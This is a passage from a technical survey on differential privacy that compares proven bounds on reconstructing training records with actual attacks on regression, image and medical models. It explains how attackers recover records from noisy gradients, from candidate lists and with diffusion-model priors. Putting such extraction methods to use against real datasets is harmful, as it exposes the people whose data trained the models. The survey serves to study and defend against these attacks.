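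Brown and colleagues prove that an accurate model for such tasks must contain a constant fraction of all the information in the dataset, even for someone who already knows the population. This alone doesn't imply that anyone can extract a record, as the parity release showed, and Brown and colleagues note that their theorems don't settle whether an efficient attacker could recover the data. But for some tasks, including one that imitates predicting the next symbol in a text, they also prove that the model must contain almost everything about a large subset of the records, which leaves very little for an attacker with unlimited computing power to guess.

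They also attacked simple classifiers trained on artificial data from the group-labelling task. The attacker, who could only query the classifier, searched for the input it assigned most confidently to a given group. On average, this recovered over 97% of the bits of records that were alone in their group. For these tasks the models held extractable copies, and Kaplan and colleagues' result offers no way to avoid that.

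More data can reduce the need for memorisation. In Brown and colleagues' setting, once the sample contains several members of every group, the learner can find the fixed bits and drop the others. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise ties the need for memorisation to cases where the learner has only one relevant example.

Compression may also avoid the need for memorisation. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) respond directly to Attias and colleagues. They project a trained model onto a random space with far fewer dimensions and round the result. They prove that every learner has a compressed version that does not memorise and has a comparable generalisation error. This error is the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training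 data, not the accuracy that Attias and colleagues' theorem requires. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) concludes from this literature that whether memorisation is needed depends heavily on how it is defined and on how the learner represents its output.

### When membership is the secret

Membership can itself be the secret, as with the addiction clinic. Gaucher and colleagues note that the first membership attacks targeted genetic studies, where being in the patient group reveals a disease. A hospital that relied on the noisy average could tell patients that nobody will recover their genome from the published table, but not that their participation will stay secret.

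Gaucher and colleagues also defend membership inference as a warning sign, because it is the simplest attack and often indicates worse leaks. That warning would be misleading for the noisy average, which reveals membership but resists reconstruction.

### Other kinds of table

The bound n·e^ε·2^(−H) holds for every population, but Kaplan and colleagues prove only for Tardos's population that H keeps pace with the privacy budget. That population has independent columns with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and real tables often have neither property.

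Suppose the ten billion columns are really 1,000 questions, each repeated ten million times. A record now has at most 1,000 bits of surprisal, but the total budget is still 250 million, so the inequality gives no protection. Reconstruction is also easy for an attacker who knows the other 49,999 records. Averaging the ten million noisy copies of each question reduces the noise to less than a fiftieth of one person's contribution, and subtracting the known records then leaves the last one. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so many columns of a genome partly repeat each other, which places genomes between this example and Tardos's instance.

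Rare attributes cause a different difficulty. If only one person in a thousand says yes to each question, a typical record has about 0.011 bits per column instead of 0.72, and at ξ = 0.5 the budget per column has to fall from nearly 0.25 to below 0.004. The averages also need to be more precise, since an error of 0.02 is 20 times a rate of 0.001. To keep the errors in ten billion such averages within 0.0005, the mechanism would need about 13 million people, far more than √d.

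## Proof: bounds for near matches and partly known records

An attacker who gets 96 of a record's 100 bits right does nearly as much harm as one who gets all of them, but the bounds on surprisal cover only exact recovery. Reconstruction robustness also covers near matches, because it counts any guess whose error, or loss, is within a tolerance η. The loss can be defined to count only the parts of a record that matter. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle) gives the example of a photograph of a car, where an attacker may want only the digits on the number plate.

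The baseline κ(η) is again the success rate of the best guess made without the release. For near matches, −log κ(η) replaces the surprisal used for exact recovery. If the record is 100 random bits, −log₂ κ is 100 bits for an exact match, 78 bits if the analyst accepts up to four errors, and 22 bits for up to 25 errors. Unlike surprisal, it is a single number for the whole prior, and the easiest target determines it. If one customer in fifty uses 1234 as a PIN, −log₂ κ(0) is 5.6 bits even for a customer with an unusual PIN. This dependence on the easiest target also causes the Mona Lisa problem.

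Nobody can calculate κ exactly for real images or texts. Bourne and Allison point out that earlier work either assumes a value or estimates one without stating how far off it could be.

### Bounding a near match

Under pure DP, the probability of a near match is at most e^ε·κ(η). The proof works as it did for the noisy average. Replacing the target's record with a fixed default lowers this probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and the attacker can then only guess blindly, which succeeds with probability at most κ(η).

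The budget removes at most 1.44ε bits from −log₂ κ. At ε = 20 that is 29 bits, so an attacker who wants the random 100-bit record exactly still faces at least 71 bits, and one who may make four errors faces at least 49. If 25 errors are acceptable, the bound gives no protection, because −log₂ κ is only 22 bits. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) shows that under approximate DP the limit on success probability becomes e^ε·κ + δ.

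Balle and colleagues proved a version for Rényi divergence. If the divergence of order α is at most ε_α, the success rate is at most

(κ·e^(ε_α))^((α−1)/α)

For zCDP, ε_α is ρα, and with the best choice of α the bound becomes exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²) as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ). DP-SGD fits this form when every step uses the whole dataset. With T steps and noise whose standard deviation is σ times the clipping length, ρ is T/(2σ²).

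The f-DP bound is tighter. Recall that f gives the lowest miss rate at each false-alarm rate, so 1 − f is the highest detection rate. For any one candidate record, an attack is in effect a test of whether that record went into the release, and it raises the alarm when its output is close to the record. If the attack would come close at rate a without the record, it can do so at rate at most 1 − f(a) with it. The average of a over all candidates is at most κ. Because the curve 1 − f bends downwards, averaging cannot raise the limit, and the success rate is at most

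1 − f(κ(η))

Hayes and colleagues derived this bound in a different form, and Kaissis and colleagues stated it in terms of f. With Gaussian noise, the bound equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the largest shift one record can cause, divided by the noise's standard deviation.

Suppose a thief wants at least three of a PIN's four digits in the right places. Each guess meets this standard for 37 of the 10,000 possible PINs, so κ is 0.0037. Under pure DP with ε = 3, the thief succeeds at most 7.4% of the time. Suppose instead the bank uses Gaussian noise with μ = 1, which does not satisfy pure DP for any ε. The table compares three valid analyses of this release.

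| Analysis | All four digits (κ = 0.0001) | At least three digits (κ = 0.0037) |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-DP with ε = 4.38, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.80% | 29% |
| Rényi (ρ = 0.5) | 0.44% | 6.4% |
| f-DP | 0.33% | 4.7% |

The first row gives a loose bound because it describes the noise by a single (ε, δ) pair. The same noise also satisfies ε = 3 with δ = 0.0015, which gives a bound of 7.6% for three digits. The curve f contains every such pair, so using it in effect applies the best pair for each κ. Here the best pair is about ε = 2.2 with δ = 0.014, although that δ is far larger than anyone would advertise as a privacy guarantee.

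Two training runs with the same stated privacy budget can therefore offer different protection. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for 100 steps of DP-SGD and gave the attacker ten candidate images. Their limit on the attacker's success is about 20% if each step uses 1% of the data and about 35% if it uses 99%. Kaissis and colleagues explain that the two runs' curves meet at the stated (ε, δ) and differ elsewhere, including at κ = 0.1.

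### One formula for several attacks

Kulynych and colleagues prove that Kaissis and colleagues' bound on reconstruction, 1 − f(baseline), also limits attribute inference and singling out. Their proof allows any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the record and the release. For attribute inference, the score is 1 if the attacker names the right attribute. For singling out, it is 1 if the attacker's description fits the unknown record. The attacker may only use descriptions that fit none of the known records. A data holder can therefore calculate the curve f once and read off the limit for each attack at that attack's baseline.

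In practice, the data holder can add less noise. For the same limit on risk, Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise than an analysis based on Rényi divergence. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, and allowed the release to add at most 15 percentage points to an attacker's success at any baseline. Under that same limit, better accounting raised accuracy from 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, to 70%.

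The data holder still has to choose a baseline. For a medical dataset that records HIV status, Kulynych and colleagues contrast a marketer, who knows only how common HIV is, with a journalist, who can look up a patient's demographics. They warn that a data holder could make a release look safe by choosing too low a baseline. With Gaussian noise and μ = 1, the release can add at most 0.3 percentage points to a baseline success rate of 0.01%, but up to 29 points to a baseline of 10%. A data holder who doesn't know who the attacker will be can use the largest possible gain, which is 38 points at a baseline of 31%.

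### Side information about the target

The baseline can also be too low by accident. In *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of handwritten digits with DP-SGD on 999 known images and one target. The target was equally likely to be any of eight images, so κ was 0.125. The attackers' success rates stayed within the f-DP bound when they knew nothing more. The rates exceeded it when the attackers also knew which digit the target showed (its label), and when they had the target image itself and only had to recognise it. In that last case, success rates were above 60% even at budgets of 4 or less, while the formula with κ = 0.125 allows about 41% at ε = 4.

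This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that the attack depends on the target only through the release. An attacker who knows the label has a different prior for each label. Suppose the eight images are two examples each of four digits. Knowing the digit leaves two candidates, so κ is 0.5, and the limit at ε = 4 rises from 41% to about 82%. The formula remains correct if the analyst works out κ separately for each piece of side information and averages. Kulynych and colleagues' version allows for this by putting side information into the prior.

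Even with a corrected baseline, an attack's success rate may have little to do with the release. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show this with an attack that ignores the release and predicts a person's race or ethnicity from their other attributes, using a model trained on public data. It was right 81% of the time on census records and 73% of the time on Texas hospital records. Someone who judged the attack by its success rate alone would conclude that the release was dangerous.

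### Reconstruction advantage

They therefore propose reconstruction advantage, which subtracts what the same attacker would achieve if the release used somebody else's record. Let Z be the target, a(Z) the attacker's side information about the target, and Z′ another record drawn from the same prior. The advantage is

Pr[attack on M(with Z) matches Z] − Pr[attack on M(with Z′) matches Z]

The attacker has a(Z) in both terms. If the attack ignores the release, the two terms are equal and the advantage is zero. General knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, also cancels because the attacker would learn it from either release. Kifer and colleagues used much the same substitution to isolate what Alice's own record adds. If the attacker has no side information about the target, the second term is the chance that the attacker's output matches a fresh record. Narcissus resiliency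 uses the same baseline but limits a ratio.

Whatever the attacker knows, the advantage is at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) · (1 − c)

where c is the chance that two records drawn from the prior are identical. At ε = 1 this is at most 46 points. At ε = 10 it is almost 100, which says very little about an attacker who starts with no idea of a PIN.

If the data holder can say what the attacker knows, a second bound is exact. Let π(z) be the prior probability of candidate z, P(y|z) the probability of release y if z is the target, and P(y) its average over the prior. The advantage is at most

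Σ over y and a of max over z̃ of Σ π(z)·(P(y|z) − P(y))

The inner sum covers the candidates that fit the side information a and are within the tolerance of the answer z̃. The best attack follows from the formula. It calculates the inner sum for every possible answer, given the release and side information, and returns the answer with the largest sum. This attack reaches the bound, so tightening the bound requires further assumptions.

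The attack doesn't always name the most probable record. Suppose one candidate has a prior probability of 90% and another 10%, and the release is twice as likely under the second. The first is still more probable, at 82%, but the attack names the second because the release is evidence for it. Naming the first would gain little, because the subtraction removes most of the credit for it.

The exact bound keeps the advantage below 10 points up to ε = 7.0 for the mechanism that prints a customer's true PIN slightly more often than any other PIN, but only up to ε = 0.4 for the equivalent mechanism on a yes-or-no answer. Other mechanisms, such as optimal unary encoding, reveal less. This method for collecting answers from people's own devices turns each answer into a row of bits, one per option, and reports the bit for the true answer correctly only half the time, so the advantage never exceeds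 50 points, however large ε is.

### How much noise this saves

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues report that choosing the noise by reconstruction advantage gives more accurate statistics than choosing it by the f-DP bound. By their formulas, the reduction in noise varies a great deal. Suppose a secret number can take ten equally likely, evenly spaced values, and a mechanism publishes a total with Laplace noise. To keep the attacker's gain below 10 points, the f-DP bound requires a noise scale of 1.44 times the range of the values. The exact bound requires only 0.47 times the range because it accounts for the difficulty of telling neighbouring values apart.

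The noise can be reduced this way only if the attacker knows little about the secret beforehand. With the smaller noise, an attacker who has already narrowed the secret down to either the highest or the lowest value can raise their success rate from 50% to 83%, a gain of 33 points instead of 10.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues calculate that, for 100 full-batch steps of DP-SGD and ten candidates, limiting the attacker's gain to 10 points requires a noise multiplier of 22. The f-DP bound requires 22.7 for the same limit, so the new measure barely reduces the noise needed in this case. If the attacker might have any side information about the target, the worst-case bound requires a multiplier of about 36.

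### Protecting only similar records

The Laplace example suggests that we can also add less noise by hiding only the difference between similar records. *Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) requires the usual inequality only when the replacement record is within a distance r of the original. The paper applies this to simple classifiers trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a public neural network computes from a text or image. The closer the replacement is, the less it can change the trained model, so the noise is proportional to r.

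The bound on near matches restricts the blind guesser to the same outputs as the attacker. Suppose a salary is equally likely to be €20,000 or €22,000, and the tolerance is €1,000. A blind guess of €21,000 is always close enough, so κ is 1 and no useful bound is possible. If the attacker has to name one of the two salaries, the blind guesser should have to as well, which makes κ one half.

Margaryan and Gupta used the median distance between records with the same label as their smallest radius. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, accuracy on seven datasets was 0.6 to 36 points higher than with standard differential privacy. The largest gain was on questions from bank customers, where accuracy rose from 27% to 64%. For an attacker with ten candidates inside the radius, the proven limit on success is 20% at ε = 2, 33% at ε = 4 and 60% at ε = 8. These limits are the same for every radius because the noise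 shrinks with the radius. At ε = 8, the best possible attack on the models with the smallest radius identified the right candidate 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the dataset. The rates for standard differential privacy were slightly lower on all seven datasets.

All these candidates were close together, so the experiment did not test what an attacker can learn about which neighbourhood the record is in. The guarantee weakens with distance. For records five times as far apart as the radius, a budget of 2 becomes a budget of 10. The guarantee does not protect the label, because Margaryan and Gupta treat records with different labels as infinitely far apart. In the banking dataset the label is the subject of the customer's question, which may be the most sensitive thing about it. In terms of surprisal, the guarantee protects the bits that pick out a record within its neighbourhood, but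 the release may reveal the bits that locate the neighbourhood.

### Ratio, difference or threshold

Each of these methods discounts what the attacker already knew, but they can give different results for the same release. Pure DP bounds the ratio of the success rate to the baseline. Kulynych et al. and Guerra-Balboa et al. subtract a baseline. Kaplan et al. first use a threshold to exclude hits on records that have lost too much of their surprisal to side information, then bound the ratio for the remaining hits.

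Suppose a bank publishes the last digit of a customer's PIN with pure DP at ε = 5. The published digit is correct 94.3% of the time and is otherwise chosen at random from the nine wrong digits. The table shows how often three attackers can name the whole PIN, and whether a correct guess counts at ξ = 0.5.

| What the attacker knew | Before | After | Ratio | Difference | Surprisal left | Does a hit count? |
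|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 0.094% | 9.4 | 0.08 points | 100% | Yes |
| The first three digits | 10% | 94.3% | 9.4 | 84 points | 25% | No |
| Two possible PINs with different last digits | 50% | 96.8% | 1.9 | 47 points | 7.5% | No |

The ratio is the same for the first two attackers, although the first still has almost no chance of opening the account and the second will probably succeed. It is lowest for the third, since a success rate of 50% can at most double. Judged by the difference, the second attacker is the most dangerous and the first is negligible.

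The surprisal threshold leads to the opposite conclusion from the difference. Under Kaplan and colleagues' definition with ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the mechanism fails because of the first attacker, who almost never succeeds. The second attacker nearly always succeeds, but those successes don't count because that attacker already knew three of the four digits.

A bank deciding whether to publish should look at the difference, because it shows how many more accounts thieves could open. If thieves knew the first three digits of a million customers' PINs, releases of this kind would raise the number of PINs they could guess correctly from 100,000 to 943,000. If they knew no digits, the number would rise from 100 to 943.

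For long records, though, the difference stays near zero until an attack almost works. The parity release reveals half of a 100-bit random record and multiplies the chance of naming the whole record by 10¹⁵, but the difference is less than one in 10¹⁵. A data holder who looked only at the difference would not notice that the release had revealed half the information, or that an attacker with the right list could find the rest. A looser tolerance wouldn't help, since each bit on its own is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

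## Controlled attacks on regression and image models

When researchers train a model themselves, they know its privacy budget, the attacker's side information and the true record, so they can compare an attack with the proven limit for the same release. Most of these experiments use images, for which the attacker's average error is often a more sensible measure than the number of hits, since a blurred face can identify someone even if no pixel is exactly right.

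### From reconstructor networks to candidate lists

Balle and colleagues first attacked linear and logistic regression. Without privacy noise, an informed attacker can recover the missing record exactly by solving a system of equations. This method does not work for neural networks, so the attacker trains a second network, the reconstructor, to infer the missing image from a classifier's weights. To produce training examples for the reconstructor, the attacker puts a substitute image in place of the missing one, trains a classifier on the resulting dataset, and repeats this with many other substitutes. The substitutes did not have to come from the same distribution as the training data. Reconstructions were much better when the attacker knew the classifier's initial weights, but the attacker did not need to know which records went into each batch.

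The reconstructor failed against DP-SGD even at large budgets. Hayes and colleagues then gave the attacker the noisy gradient from every training step as well as the final model. This doesn't change the privacy budget, because the usual accounting for DP-SGD already covers an attacker who sees all of these gradients. Their attack subtracts the known records' gradients and searches for an image whose gradients fit what remains. On 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), its average error at large budgets was orders of magnitude smaller than the reconstructor's. It began to work between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on MNIST, and between ε = 1,000 and ε = 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The reconstructor's failure was therefore weak evidence that those budgets were safe.

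A third attack also uses side information, a list of ten images that includes the target. The attacker checks how well each image's gradients align with the noisy ones. Hayes and colleagues tried this on a classifier pretrained on public photographs, with only its last layer trained privately on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate came close to their upper bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100, while the older bound based on Rényi divergence guaranteed no protection at ε = 10 or 100. The classifier's accuracy was 62%, 89% and 91% at these three budgets, compared with 94% without privacy.

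For short lists, this attack comes close to the bound, so neither can be improved much. But picking one image out of ten takes only 3.3 bits of information, and the gap between attack and bound widened as the list grew. The result is therefore a poor guide to attacks in which the attacker has no list and must reconstruct a whole photograph.

### An entropy bound on the average error

Chuan Guo and colleagues published an early lower bound on average error in 2022. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the bound on mean squared error is 1/(4(e^ε − 1)), which is only about 0.00001 at ε = 10. Hayes and colleagues found that this was very far below the error of their best attack. Bourne and Allison point out that the bound also assumes an unbiased attacker. Attackers who use side information are usually biased, because they shift each guess towards what is typical.

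Max Cairney-Leeming, Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli avoid this assumption in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*. Their bound depends on the target's differential entropy h, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, which uses probability densities instead of probabilities. Let x be a record of d numbers, x̂ the attacker's reconstruction, and D the average squared distance between them. The proof has three steps:

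1. As the order α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence in the definition of zCDP becomes the average logarithm of the probability ratio. This average is at most ρ for any two neighbouring datasets, so the mutual information between the target and the release is also at most ρ, in natural-log units.
2. The attacker computes x̂ from the release and the other records. If the target is independent of those records, the mutual information between x and x̂ is at most ρ too.
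3. Once the attacker has x̂, any remaining uncertainty about x is uncertainty about the error x − x̂. For a given average squared size D, a Gaussian error has the highest entropy, (d/2)·ln(2πeD/d). The reconstruction must therefore have removed at least h(x) − (d/2)·ln(2πeD/d) of the entropy, and by step 2 this is at most ρ.

The last step comes from rate-distortion theory, which deals with how much information a compressed copy needs for a given accuracy. If the units are chosen so that the average squared length of x is d, rearranging gives

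D/d ≥ (1/(2πe)) · e^(2(h(x) − ρ)/d)

The left side is the relative squared error. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an attacker who always guesses zero (the average record if the data are centred). If the record consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, h(x) is (d/2)·ln(2πe) and the right side becomes e^(−2ρ/d). The relative error is at least 0.82 at ρ = 0.1d and at least 0.14 at ρ = d.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072. If the pixels' colour values were independent and Gaussian, the attacker's squared error at ρ = 307 would be at least 82% of a blind guesser's. By the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵, ρ = 307 corresponds to about ε = 430, while ε = 8 corresponds to ρ of about 1.

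Balle and colleagues had proved that a budget much smaller than d prevents reconstruction of such records. It was still unclear whether reconstruction becomes possible above d.

### Rebuilding a record from a noisy regression

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues attack linear regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of a record's numbers. The data holder finds the best weights, adds Gaussian noise to them and publishes the noisy weights. To limit each record's influence, the data holder clips the prediction error for that record and adds a penalty on large weights.

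At the best weights, the influences of all the records and of the penalty cancel out. Each record's influence is the record itself multiplied by its clipped prediction error r. Moving the target to the other side gives

Σ rᵢxᵢ + nλθ = −r·x

The sum runs over the known records, θ is the vector of best weights, n is the number of records and λ is the strength of the penalty. An informed attacker who had θ could compute the left side, which equals the target's record multiplied by an unknown number. If the record is a photograph, the attacker would have the picture or its negative, at an unknown contrast. The attacker can try both signs and estimate the contrast from the typical size of a record.

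The attacker has only the noisy weights, so the left side is slightly wrong. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the relative squared error is at most a constant times d/ρ with high probability. As with the noisy average, collecting more data doesn't help the target.

In experiments on synthetic records with between 10 and 10,000 numbers, the boundary between failed and successful attacks lay near ρ = d. When plotted against ρ/d, the error curves for different dimensions coincided. The same happened for ImageNet photographs of elephants and pandas, shrunk to sizes between 12 and 12,288 numbers. Each point averages only three attacks for synthetic records and six for photographs, but the agreement across so many sizes is stronger evidence than any single point.

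The transition is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a data holder publishes a noisy copy of one record, with Gaussian noise that satisfies ρ-zCDP for records of squared length d. The best relative error for a Gaussian-like record is then about 1/(1 + ρ/(2d)), which is 0.95 at ρ = 0.1d, 0.67 at ρ = d, 0.17 at ρ = 10d and 0.02 at ρ = 100d. The entropy bound falls much faster, to 2 × 10⁻⁹ at ρ = 10d. The attack and the bound therefore agree on the scale at which protection fails, but the bound is not a useful estimate of the actual error at, for example, ρ = 5d.

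### Side information in the form of a subspace

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a photograph contains far less uncertainty than 3,072 independent numbers. In the simplest case, every record lies in a flat s-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows, so the attacker can discard all the noise outside it. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that this moves the transition from ρ ≈ d to ρ ≈ s. The d-dimensional bound is useless here because differential entropy falls without limit as a distribution collapses onto a subspace, so they apply the same argument within the subspace.

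Side information can greatly weaken the bound. At ρ = 1,000, a reconstruction of a record of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers has a relative error of at least 0.52. If the record instead lies in a known 100-dimensional subspace, the budget ρ is ten times the relevant dimension, and the bound guarantees practically no protection.

In the experiments, the attacker estimated the subspace from the known training records with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. On synthetic records of 1,000 numbers, the error curves for different values of s coincided when plotted against ρ/s. They also coincided for frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, except when the attacker kept too few directions. With only ten directions, the error stopped falling even as the budget grew, because ten directions cannot describe a whole photograph.

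An attacker can therefore recover less of the picture at a smaller budget. Ten directions contain only the coarsest features, but exposing them takes a budget of order 10 instead of 3,072. By the standard conversion, ρ = 10 is about ε = 31 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while ρ = 3,072 is about ε = 3,400. A coarse picture of a frog may be harmless, but the coarse features of a medical scan could include a large tumour.

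Real photographs do not lie in a flat subspace, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave curved ones for future work. Their attack results also cover only linear regression with noise added at the end. The lower bound applies to any zCDP mechanism, but using it for real images requires knowing the images' entropy.

### Estimating the entropy of images

Bourne and Allison estimate this entropy from a sample of images. Their bound covers an informed attacker who sees every step of DP-SGD and knows the population distribution. They report the result as a reconstruction ratio, which is the attacker's root-mean-square error divided by the error of the best guess without the release. A ratio of 1 means the release doesn't help the attacker, and smaller ratios allow better reconstructions.

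Estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions would take too many images. Bourne and Allison therefore rotate the data, which leaves squared distances unchanged, and split the result into blocks of at most 32 numbers. They add artificial noise to smooth out the discrete pixel values, and later subtract its exact contribution to the error. They then estimate each block's entropy from the sample. Their estimator underestimates entropy on average, which is safe because lower entropy gives a weaker bound, and they subtract a further margin to reach 95% confidence. The analyst calculates the other input, the mutual information between the target and the training run, from the amount of noise and the share of the data used in each step. Both inputs are available before training starts.

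The analyst can choose what kind of error to measure. Pixel error is a crude measure of resemblance because shifting a face slightly to one side changes many pixels but leaves the person recognisable. Bourne and Allison therefore also use LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network computes from each image and is meant to match human judgements of similarity. An analyst could also measure error on a single region of the image or on a coarse version of it.

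The table gives their bounds for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the model was trained to predict whether each person was labelled male. Without differential privacy, its accuracy was 97.1%.

| ε | Information about one image (bits, at most) | Lowest ratio, pixels | Lowest ratio, LPIPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 92.3% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 95.4% |
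| 8 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 95.7% |
| 16 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

At ε = 8, the pixel bound was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four datasets tested. At ε = 16, the guarantee for CelebA still means that the average error must be at least half that of a blind guess, and the model loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

The collapse between ε = 16 and ε = 64 mostly reflects a limit on what the analyst can certify. A sample of n images cannot give an entropy estimate more than log₂ n bits above the entropy of the artificial noise. For the 44,000 CelebA images in the sample, this limit is about 15 bits, and at ε = 32 the training run may reveal 13 bits. A face almost certainly has far more than 15 bits of surprisal, but this method cannot establish that from a sample of this size.

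### The gap between the bound and the best attack

Bourne and Allison also attacked DP-SGD, using a simple model whose gradient is the training image. They adapted Hayes and colleagues' attack, which uses a list of candidates, to the harder and more realistic case where the list doesn't contain the target. The attacker has 58,000 other digits or 44,000 other faces, calculates how well each would explain the noisy updates, and returns an average of the images weighted accordingly.

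No average error fell below the bound, but the gap was large. The researchers traced most of it by comparing DP-SGD with a codebook, a release designed to help the attacker. The codebook identifies which of a fixed set of typical images is closest to the target. With 256 typical images, it reveals 8 bits. The table gives the reconstruction ratios, measured in pixels, for handwritten digits at that level of leakage.

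| What the ratio describes | Ratio |
|---|---|
| General bound | 0.40 |
| Bound for the codebook, charging each block only for what it leaks | 0.66 |
| Attack on the codebook | 0.69 |
| Attack on one step of DP-SGD that uses all the data | 0.85 |
| Attack on 100 steps of DP-SGD that each use 2% of the data | 0.92 |

Dividing the image into blocks loosens the bound most. A release that reveals 8 bits about an image can't reveal 8 separate bits about every block, but the general bound has to allow for all 8 being about any one block. Once Bourne and Allison correct for this, the bound for the codebook is almost tight. DP-SGD is harder to attack than the codebook because its bits are less useful. They describe a noisy gradient in every direction at once, while the codebook's bits all help to identify the nearest typical image.

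DP-SGD probably protects images better than the general bound guarantees, but how much better is uncertain. A weak attack or an overestimate of the leakage could explain part of the remaining gap. At 72 bits the attack on CelebA still had a ratio of 0.71 to 0.73, even though the bound was zero. An average of other people's faces can only approximate a new face, and the attacker's collection held no near duplicates of the targets. For digits, the collection held many near duplicates, and the ratio fell to 0.62 for the single step. The attacker's collection of images thus limited the attack more than the privacy noise did.

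### One exposed record behind a good average

Some people's errors can fall below a bound on average error. When the release revealed at most 0.72 bits, the errors for between 9% and 40% of the 100 targets fell below the bound, depending on the dataset and the measure. At 8 bits, no more than 3% did.

Most of these people were probably not exposed by the release. At 0.72 bits, the attack was barely better than a blind guess on average, and an attacker who has seen nothing can already come close to an ordinary-looking face by guessing the average face. To tell whether a release exposed a particular person, an analyst needs that person's own baseline, for the same reason that surprisal is more useful than entropy for judging a single record.

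An average can also hide a serious leak. Suppose a release lets an attacker rebuild one photograph perfectly but reveals nothing about 999 others that are equally hard to guess. The reconstruction ratio is √0.999, or 0.9995, so the release looks almost perfectly safe. For CelebA at ε = 8, the certified ratio is 0.70. That average is consistent with an attacker rebuilding about half the photographs perfectly and learning nothing about the rest.

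Differential privacy rules out most such cases because it protects each record separately. At ε = 8, the release can lower an informed attacker's surprisal about anyone by at most 11.5 bits, apart from rare exceptions due to δ. That is far too little to reveal an unfamiliar face, but it could be enough if the attacker has already narrowed the target down to a few hundred photographs. This person would barely affect an average over the population, so a data holder also needs a limit for individual records. At very large budgets, that limit also becomes too weak to help.

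### Medical images at ε = 10¹²

*Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) argues that even enormous privacy budgets are worth using. The study trained models on three medical datasets and compared the proven limit on a worst-case attacker's success with the results of an actual attack. In the actual attack, the attacker can change the model to make it leak more, but knows nothing about the images except their dimensions. The attack counts as successful if the structural similarity between the image and any reconstruction exceeds 80%.

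The table gives results for RadImageNet, which has over 1.3 million scans, and for a set of 131 liver scans on which the model had to outline tumours. The score for RadImageNet is a correlation between the predicted and true diagnoses, and the score for the liver scans is the overlap between the predicted and true tumour outlines.

| Dataset | ε | Score | Worst-case limit | Tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
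| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 32 | 70.0% | 13% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | No privacy | 71.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver tumours | 8 | 3.0% | 18% | 0% |
| Liver tumours | 20 | 5.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Liver tumours | 10⁹ | 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver tumours | No privacy | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

The case for a large budget is strongest for the liver scans. At ε = 8 the model barely finds any tumours, and at ε = 10⁹ it does as well as it does without differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They also say that very large budgets can make reconstruction impossible, but the experiment doesn't support this. The proven limit on reconstruction at those budgets is 100%, so the only evidence of protection is that one attack failed.

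The attack failed because the noise was much stronger than the image. The attacker makes the model's gradient equal to the image, so the noisy gradient is a noisy copy of the image. By the usual formula for Gaussian noise, one training step at the noise level in the RadImageNet attack has a ρ of only about 170, although the stated budget was ε = 10¹². In a 224 × 224-pixel scan, the noise on each pixel is as strong as the image at ρ ≈ 25,000, half the number of pixels. At ρ ≈ 170, an attacker who treats each pixel separately would see almost nothing but noise. An attacker who knows what scans look like has fewer dimensions to recover and could do much better.

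### Diffusion models as side information

Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on the medical study, raise this objection in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*. They consider an attacker without prior knowledge far too weak for images, whose general structure is well known, and the attacker in Hayes and colleagues' experiments too strong, because that attacker's list includes the target.

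Schwethelm and colleagues give their own attacker a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures in small steps. The model normally starts from pure noise and generates a new image. The attacker instead starts it from the noisy copy obtained from the gradient, at the step whose noise level matches the copy's. Because the usual procedure adds fresh randomness as it runs, they use a deterministic version that stays closer to the input.

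The researchers found that the diffusion model strongly affected reconstruction, and that the effect depended on how closely the model's training images resembled the target. Neither of the bounds they tested predicted this effect well. In their illustration, a weak privacy guarantee allows an accurate copy of a face, while a stronger one hides certain details but still reveals general personal attributes. They suggest showing such pictures to people without technical training who must choose a privacy budget.

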